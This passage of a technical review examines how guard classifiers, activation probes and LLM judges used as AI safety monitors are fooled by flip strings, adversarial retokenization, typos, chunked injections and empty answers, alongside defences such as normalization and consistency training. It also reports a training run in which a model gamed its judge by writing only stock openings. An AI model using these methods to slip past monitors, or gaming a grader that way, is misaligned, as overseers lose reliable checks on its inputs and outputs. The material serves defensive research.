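An attacker can also leave every word intact and add a short string that changes the classifier's verdict. Schulz and Yeung (2025) in *EchoGram* first noticed this in an older version of HiddenLayer's own classifier and attribute it to unbalanced training data. Developers usually take harmless examples from ordinary datasets and malicious ones from hacking contests and collections of jailbreaks. If a string occurs almost only in the harmless examples, the classifier learns to associate it with safe input.

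Schulz and Yeung looked for such strings by either comparing public datasets of the two kinds or going through the guard's vocabulary token by token. They added each candidate to 100 prompts that the guard had flagged and counted how many verdicts changed. Most of the strings are nonsense, so they tend to have little effect on the target model.

Schulz and Yeung found that some strings worked only in combination against Qwen3Guard, an open guard with 600 million parameters. In a much simplified picture, a guard adds up points for each token and flags any total above zero. If an injection scores 5 points and each flipping string scores −3, one string leaves a total of 2, which the guard still flags, but two bring it to −1. The same combinations worked on the 4-billion-parameter version, so a moderately larger guard isn't necessarily safer.

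Adding strings typical of malicious examples to innocent sentences also caused false alarms, and an attacker could send many such sentences to hide a real attack among them. Schulz and Yeung argue that one string could work on many platforms because developers train their guards on similar data. They give a handful of examples, including some from a commercial product, but no overall success rates. In this attack, the tokenizer's vocabulary is mainly a convenient list of strings to try. The weakness comes from the training data and would exist with any tokenizer.

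Two other attacks exploit how software presents text to the guard. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that guards that inspect a long input in separate pieces can miss an instruction spread thinly across all the pieces. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) shows that content imitating a guard's own prompt can make the guard grade a harmless passage instead of the harmful request.

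### Cleaning up the text

The simplest defence is to normalize the text first, which means removing invisible characters and converting unusual ones to their standard forms. Yeung recommends this, along with inspecting both the raw text and its tokens. Normalization takes little compute and should stop most hidden messages, but some of the characters it changes or removes have legitimate uses, such as choosing between two versions of an emoji. It also doesn't stop attacks that add a letter to a word, because the added letter is a normal character.

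Normalization can even create a weakness if only the guard receives the cleaned text. Prompt Guard 2 deletes spaces that remain in the target model's input, and Chester used this mismatch to make the guard misread words. Cleaning the text once and giving both models the same version is safer.

Software can also detect unusual text from its tokens. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes filtering prompts by their average number of characters per token, which falls when the text contains few words from the tokenizer's vocabulary. The study encoded prompts in five ways, including Base64 and simple ciphers, and compared their averages with those of the originals under four tokenizers. The difference was highly statistically significant for all four. But in a large sample even a small difference can be statistically significant, so this result doesn't show how many harmless prompts the filter would block.

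The average number of characters per token is also a poor way to find small changes. A prompt of 200 characters in 50 tokens has an average of 4.0. If an extra letter turns one token into three, the average falls to 201 / 52 = 3.87, well within the normal range. Invisible text is much easier to catch, since each character takes three or four tokens in DeepSeek's tokenizer. But a strict threshold would also block ordinary messages in languages such as Odia, which tokenizers cut into very small pieces.

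### Changing the guard

Giving the guard the target's tokenizer removes one source of disagreement between them, but the guard can still understand text less well than the target does. LlamaGuard shares Llama 3's tokenizer and still missed more harmful requests when Geh and colleagues retokenized them. SelfGrader goes further and uses the target model itself as the guard. On Llama 3, this added 0.77 seconds to a 0.86-second response and blocked 6.3% of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious. A request that misleads the target about its purpose might also mislead a guard built from the same model.

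Switching to a Unigram guard usually means changing model families and training a new model. *TokenBreak*'s translation step avoids that, but some attacks still work. Neither option protects against hyphens or unfortunate word boundaries, so a Unigram tokenizer is useful but not enough of a defence on its own.

Training guards on altered text addresses the problem more directly, and is one of the TokenBreak team's suggestions (The Hacker News, 2025). This training requires examples of each kind of alteration, and a guard that learns to flag odd spelling may block people who make typos. It also tends to protect best against the attacks in the training data. In chat models, for example, consistency training protected against random typos much better than against carefully chosen ones.

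Kanwat found the same limit in guards. Training a small guard called Shieldstral to score content at least as high as its most harmful part cut the success rate of Kanwat's attack from 75% to about 1%. The guard's accuracy on normal text barely changed. But a program that could see the guard's scores and adapt to them still got 47 of 50 harmful requests through. For 26 of those 47, adding ordinary harmless text also worked, without any imitation of the prompt. Putting reserved tokens, which text can't produce, around the content lowered the number from 47 to 34. Without the training, these tokens didn't help, because the guard had never learned what they meant.

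A simpler filter, which flags anything resembling the guard's prompt, also flagged 58.6% of harmless texts with a similar layout, such as forms and chat logs. It missed most imitations of the prompt that used Spanish or Chinese labels.

For long inputs, the strictest solution is to let the target read only what the guard has inspected as a whole. Many guards can take in only 512 tokens at once, so this would give up most of the target's ability to handle long documents. Zhou and colleagues propose instead to add up weak signals from neighbouring pieces. In their example, three consecutive pieces had risk scores of 0.3184, 0.3218 and 0.3157, each below the guard's threshold of 0.5. They subtract 0.1093, a level that harmless text rarely exceeds, from each score and add the results:

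0.2091 + 0.2125 + 0.2064 = 0.628

The total is above the threshold, so the guard catches the attack. But this is one example, and its harmful fragments are grouped at the end of each piece. Scattering the fragments within each piece got past Prompt Guard 2 almost every time, and Zhou and colleagues don't show that adding up the scores stops that version.

### Checking the answer as well

A guard that checks the model's answer is harder to fool with altered prompts, because a model that receives a misspelled request will usually reply in normal spelling. The attacker then has to get the model to disguise its answer too, as in the Emoji Attack. But the service has to generate the answer first, then either delay it or risk showing part of it before checking it.

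In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ordinary jailbreaks, moving Llama Guard from the request to the answer lowered the success rate only from 9.20% to 8.79%, and two other guards did slightly worse. All three raised fewer false alarms, though, and Llama Guard's false-alarm rate on harmless requests fell from 1.44% to 0.25%. The experiment used one position at a time, so it doesn't show how much a service would gain from checking both.

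### Are attackers using these methods?

Yeung writes that attackers increasingly exploit tokenization but names no incident. The TokenBreak and EchoGram teams report only their own tests, some of them on commercial guards. Both teams worked for HiddenLayer, which sells security products, so the company's claims about how widespread the danger is need independent evidence. One of its products identifies a model's family, which indicates whether TokenBreak is likely to work on that model.

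The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that attackers don't use these methods. A guard that misses an attack raises no alarm, and the altered word looks like a typo to anyone who reads the message later. TokenBreak advises companies to log their guards' mistakes and look for patterns, which could also reveal whether attackers are using these methods.

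## Do these quirks weaken monitors that read a model's activations or judge its output?

Besides guard models, developers use probes and judges as monitors. A probe is trained on the model's activations to flag malicious requests. It adds little computation because the model produces the activations anyway, and those activations depend on the exact tokens the model received. A judge is a language model that grades another model's output as text. Unusual token boundaries can mislead a probe, but they disappear before the text reaches a judge, so only the characters themselves can mislead the judge.

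### A probe that fails with the model

Wolf and colleagues tested how retokenization affects probes on OLMo 2 7B. They trained two probes on canonically tokenized prompts, both reading the last layer at the last token of the chat template. The refusal probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The topic probe sorts harmful prompts into six groups, such as fraud and malware. The table shows each probe's accuracy on 63 new harmful prompts.

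| Tokenization of the prompt | Refusal probe | Topic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, with as many added tokens as the attack | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Adversarial | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Random cuts lowered the accuracy of both probes. The adversarial search lowered the refusal probe's accuracy by another 28.6 percentage points but did not lower the topic probe's any further (always guessing the most common topic would give 35%). The attacked model still represents the request's topic but largely lacks the signal that normally precedes a refusal, which is mismatched generalization in the activations.

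The search was only for cuts that made the model comply, but these cuts also made the probe label 68% of the harmful prompts as harmless. A monitor of this kind is therefore likely to fail on the same prompts as the model. An attacker can also target a probe directly. When Wolf and colleagues searched for cuts that fooled the topic probe, it misclassified 36 of the 49 prompts it had previously classified correctly, while the refusal probe still classified 90.5% of all the prompts correctly. That test used an earlier version of the attack with a faulty chat template, and they haven't rerun it.

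These results may not apply to every safety probe. The refusal probe reads activations at the end of the template, which mostly reflect whether the model will refuse. A detector such as Latent Guard, which uses the separate harmfulness signal, might work better on retokenized requests, but Wolf and colleagues didn't test one.

They conclude that the attack removes the refusal signal rather than moving it somewhere the probe can't detect, because a newly fitted probe did no better. But for the untrained model, both probes were fitted to the same canonical activations, so the new one was bound to give the same result. Fitting a probe to retokenized prompts would be a better test.

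The later layers still respond to the refusal signal when it is restored. Wolf and colleagues took 80 retokenized prompts that had produced unsafe answers and added a refusal direction to the residual stream at layer 16, from the end of the prompt onwards. The model then refused 78.7% of the requests, and 5.0% of its answers were unsafe. With a random direction of the same length, it never refused, and 92.5% of its answers were unsafe. But in an earlier run, the refusal direction also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts. Adding this direction might therefore overcome many attacks, whatever their mechanism, but it is too blunt to use as a defence.

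### What consistency training does for the probe

Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to retokenized prompts as it does to canonical ones, also restored the probe's performance. Wolf and colleagues searched for new adversarial tokenizations against each trained model, but kept the probe they had fitted before the training.

| Training | Harmful prompts the old probe recognized under attack |
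|---|---|
| None | 31.7% |
| Matching probabilities, harmless prompts only | 33.3% |
| Matching probabilities, harmful and harmless prompts | 92.1% |
| Matching residual streams, harmful and harmless prompts | 98.4% |

The signal returned in its original direction, so a developer who trains a model this way may be able to keep an existing monitor.

Training on harmless prompts alone barely helped the probe, even though it moved the vectors for retokenized harmful prompts much closer to the canonical ones. For a two-dimensional example of how this can happen, suppose the canonical vector is (10, 3), where the second number is the refusal signal, and the attack changes it to (3, −1). The squared distance between them is 7² + 4² = 65. If training restores only the first number, the vector becomes (10, −1) and the squared distance falls 75% to 16, but the refusal signal is still −1. A probe can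 therefore fail even when the representations are similar on average.

All these experiments used one model, and the attack works only if the attacker can choose the token IDs directly. For a service that accepts only text, spelling is the more relevant problem.

### Ordinary typos

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe to recognize prompt injections, jailbreaks and other malicious messages from Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of the user's message. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless messages, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious ones. After an average of 3.3 small changes per message, such as a mistyped letter or a full stop instead of a question mark, it caught 85.4%.

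A typo changes the model's activations sharply but briefly. In three models, one wrong letter rotated the vector at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average. Within about ten tokens, the effect fell below 15% of its initial size. A probe that reads a single position is therefore most vulnerable to errors just before that position. Probes that combine many positions handle such errors much better, but some do badly when typos are spread across the message. The next table shows the change in the share of malicious messages caught, in percentage points.

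| What the probe reads | Changes near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| The last position | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 positions | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Average of all positions, after an MLP | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All positions, weighted by attention | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| The strongest signals at any position | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Averaging across positions dilutes a single error but not widespread errors. Probes that weight or select positions can instead rely on the undamaged ones.

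David and colleagues also tried to repair the single-position probe. Training it on messages with random typos raised its detection rate on the altered messages from 85.4% to 93.8%. A better method uses the rapid decay. The software copies the model's stored state after the user's message, adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the copy, reads the probe at the end of that text and discards the copy. With this method, the probe caught 98.7% of malicious messages with changes near the end and 99.3% of those without such changes. Any-Depth Alignment uses a temporary copy in a similar way.

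It is unclear how much of the damage comes from tokenization. David and colleagues measured the angles using typos that left the number of tokens in a word unchanged, so a word's vector can rotate without the word splitting into more tokens. When they tested the probe, they didn't separate the effect of this splitting from the other effects of typos.

### Could a model's early layers warn of a misread word?

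A monitor could also check whether the model has understood a word at all. Busigin and Pinter built a predictor that reads an early layer to estimate whether detokenization will succeed. They ranked artificially split words by canonicity, their measure of similarity to the whole word. They then averaged the early vectors at the last fragment for the top fifth and the bottom fifth. The predictor's direction and score are

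d = (m_good − m_bad) / |m_good − m_bad|

score = h · d

where m_good and m_bad are the two averages and h is the vector for a new word. A high score predicts success.

In Llama 2-7B, the predictor works at layer 2 of 32. It separated successful from failed splits with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words. When Busigin and Pinter put the split words into Wikipedia sentences and fitted the direction on those, the AUROC was 0.97. A direction fitted to isolated words still reached 0.91 on other words in sentences. Shuffling the labels reduced the score to chance. Across twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences.

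The calculation needs only one dot product per word, and the result is available before the model writes its answer. In principle, software could then ask the user for clarification or try a different segmentation. But Busigin and Pinter's test was easier than real use would be, because it left out the middle 60% of words, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart. False alarms could also add up in a long message. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of well-read words would produce about ten false alarms in a message with 200 such words.

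The researchers also trained the predictor only on words that have their own token, and they chose where to split them. Nobody knows yet how well it works on misspellings or on rare names that the tokenizer always splits, where a warning would be most useful. Low canonicity also doesn't always mean the model misread the word, since some of these splits still lead to the same prediction as the whole word.

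It might also miss adversarial tokenization. That attack works only if the model understands the request, so the most effective ways of splitting the text may be ones that the early layers reassemble well. Software can check for retokenized input more simply by comparing the tokens it received with the canonical ones for the same text.

### Do probes detect harm or the style of a dataset?

Probes can fail on normal text if they have learned the wrong cue. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate a set of harmful requests from a set of harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same sets, but did much worse on harmful requests from other collections. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected only 29.0% of one collection and 41.7% of another. With different harmful training data, it detected 7.5% and 15.2%.

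A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the original sets, so the high scores don't show that the probes use the model's understanding of harm.

The researchers tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent, such as "bread" for "bomb", and keep the rest of the sentence. The Llama probe wrongly flagged 79.4% of the cleaned requests from AdvBench. After GPT-4o paraphrased these requests, the probe correctly classified 96.0% of them as harmless. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain threatening words, such as one about how to kill a Python process.

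These tests are good evidence that the probes rely on phrasing and vocabulary. But the recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret, because the same kind of probe also labelled most harmful requests from unfamiliar collections as harmless. It may do the same with nearly any text that doesn't resemble its harmful training examples. The study shows what these probes learned from their data, not what the model represents. If all the harmful examples come from one source and all the harmless ones from another, a probe can succeed by recognizing the source.

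Later work with more varied data found smaller losses. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on several of 13 datasets at a time and tested them on one they had left out. They cite an earlier study by Fomin in which the AUROC of malicious-prompt classifiers fell by 8 to 16 points out of 100 in this kind of test. AUROC measures only whether malicious prompts tend to score higher than harmless ones. A probe can rank unfamiliar prompts fairly well even if its old threshold misclassifies most of them, so accuracy can fall much further than AUROC.

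David and Fomin also tried adding a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it. Reading the probe at the end of this instruction improved detection in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, though the choice of categories in the instruction made little difference. The table shows the average gain in AUROC, in points.

| Text added after the message | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
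|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| Classify as A or B, without definitions | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |

Naming the real categories did help the probe when false alarms were limited to 1%. David and Fomin don't claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness itself. The results show that a prompt's format can also improve a monitor, and that one can't tell from a higher score which property the probe has learned.

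### Features that respond to "wait"

Some monitors use features from a sparse autoencoder instead of a single probe. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers name each feature based on the text that activates it, but a name such as "reasoning" can be wrong.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) picked features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that activated each feature most strongly into text without any reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. For the remaining features, a language model wrote other non-reasoning text that activated them, and paraphrased real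 reasoning until they stopped activating. No feature met all of the researchers' criteria for tracking reasoning.

Ma and colleagues use an idealized mathematical model to explain how an autoencoder can keep a surface cue and lose the behaviour that usually comes with it. Suppose a cue word such as "wait" adds 1 to the activations in a single direction. The meaning of the reasoning also has a strength of 1, but it spreads over 100 directions because people can express it in many ways, so a typical component is only 1/√100 = 0.1. A penalty for using many features subtracts a fixed amount from every component and sets any component smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.3, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7 and nearly all the components of the meaning become zero. Their theorem implies that on average at most 0.3% of the meaning's squared strength survives in this example.

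Small changes can also switch off a feature when an autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. In an example from *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), a feature ranks 128th for a sentence about ad blockers but 134th for a paraphrase, which is low enough for the autoencoder to drop it.

One proposed repair is to train the autoencoder on activations averaged over a passage instead of on those of single tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Token Scale*, using a Qwen model and passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They counted a feature as meaningful if its strongest examples shared a concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. In a random sample of features, 34.8% passed this test, compared with 17.2% for a standard token-by-token autoencoder. With the usual cue words removed, the new features detected 66% of the places where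 a model reconsidered its reasoning, while the standard ones detected less than 5%. Averaging reduces the influence of individual tokens, so it should also help with typos and odd segmentations, although the study didn't test either. But almost two thirds of the sampled features still failed the test, and a monitor that averages over a passage can't show which token caused an alarm.

### Judges that approve empty answers

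Judges are similarly vulnerable to surface cues. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how they found this when a reinforcement learning run collapsed. During training, a judge compared the model's answers with correct reference answers. The model began to write only stock openings such as "Solution", and the judge kept approving them.

They then gave twelve judges ten empty answers to questions from five benchmarks. The answers included a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:". The next table shows how often some of the judges approved them. The last column gives the highest rate for any one answer on any one benchmark.

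| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with empty openings added to the training | 0.1% | 2.9% |

For the last row, the researchers kept only the first sentence of 20,000 model answers, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. None of the fragments matched the ten test answers, so the judge learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. Its agreement with human graders remained high. But most of the improvement over the original Qwen model came from ordinary training as a judge, and the extra examples mainly removed the worst remaining cases.

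Having the judge reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote over five attempts didn't reliably help. It lowered the average false-approval rate for Qwen2.5 72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for the 7B model from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the judge worked much better in mathematics. When the 72B model saw only the answer and the reference, its false-approval rate on a set of school problems fell from 87.6% to zero. This may be because a judge that sees the question solves it and then checks its own solution against the reference. On more open-ended questions, hiding the question lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs the question to grade such answers.

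The tokenizer doesn't cause this effect, because the empty answers are ordinary text in its canonical tokenization. The researchers didn't trace the effect to a circuit. Their judges graded correctness, so the rates don't apply directly to judges that look for harmful behaviour. All the general-purpose models tested are also now old. Anyone who uses a judge as a monitor can easily run the same check by giving it empty answers and counting how many it approves.

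### When the monitor's tokens differ from the model's

Many systems log conversations as text, and a monitor that examines them later has to tokenize them again. Suppose a model writes "penguin" as "peng" + "uin". The log contains "penguin", and the tokenizer turns it into "p" + "enguin". *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents, calls this token drift, which occurs whenever

encode(decode(tokens)) ≠ tokens

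*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes the same problem. According to *Polar* (2026), it is common in agents because model providers often return text or structured tool calls instead of token numbers. These papers study reinforcement learning, where drift attaches rewards to tokens the model never wrote, so any implications for monitors are an inference.

Drift should normally be rare in a model's own output. A version of OLMo 2 that Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned on canonical text wrote about one non-canonical token in 10,000. The share was 5.9% after low-rate training with StochasTok, which varies the segmentation of answers as well as prompts. Inputs can differ far more from the canonical segmentation if an attacker chooses the token numbers.

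Re-encoding helps a monitor that only has to recognize a harmful request, because it undoes adversarial token splits. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the refusal probe correctly classified every harmful prompt in canonical form. A monitor that ran the model again on the logged text could therefore catch a request that the model had failed to refuse the first time.

Re-encoding a text log is a disadvantage when investigating why the model behaved as it did. The second run produces different activations, so the refusal signal may look normal even though it was missing when the model complied. A text log can also hide the difference between a real control token and the same characters typed by a user. Re-encoding treats both the same way, so an investigator can't tell whether the model received a real marker for a new speaker.

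Storing the token numbers along with the text avoids this choice. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a training system that keeps the original numbers throughout and tokenizes only new messages. A monitor with such a log could replay exactly what the model processed, then run the canonical tokenization of the same text. A sharp difference between the probe's scores on the two runs would be a reason to inspect the conversation.
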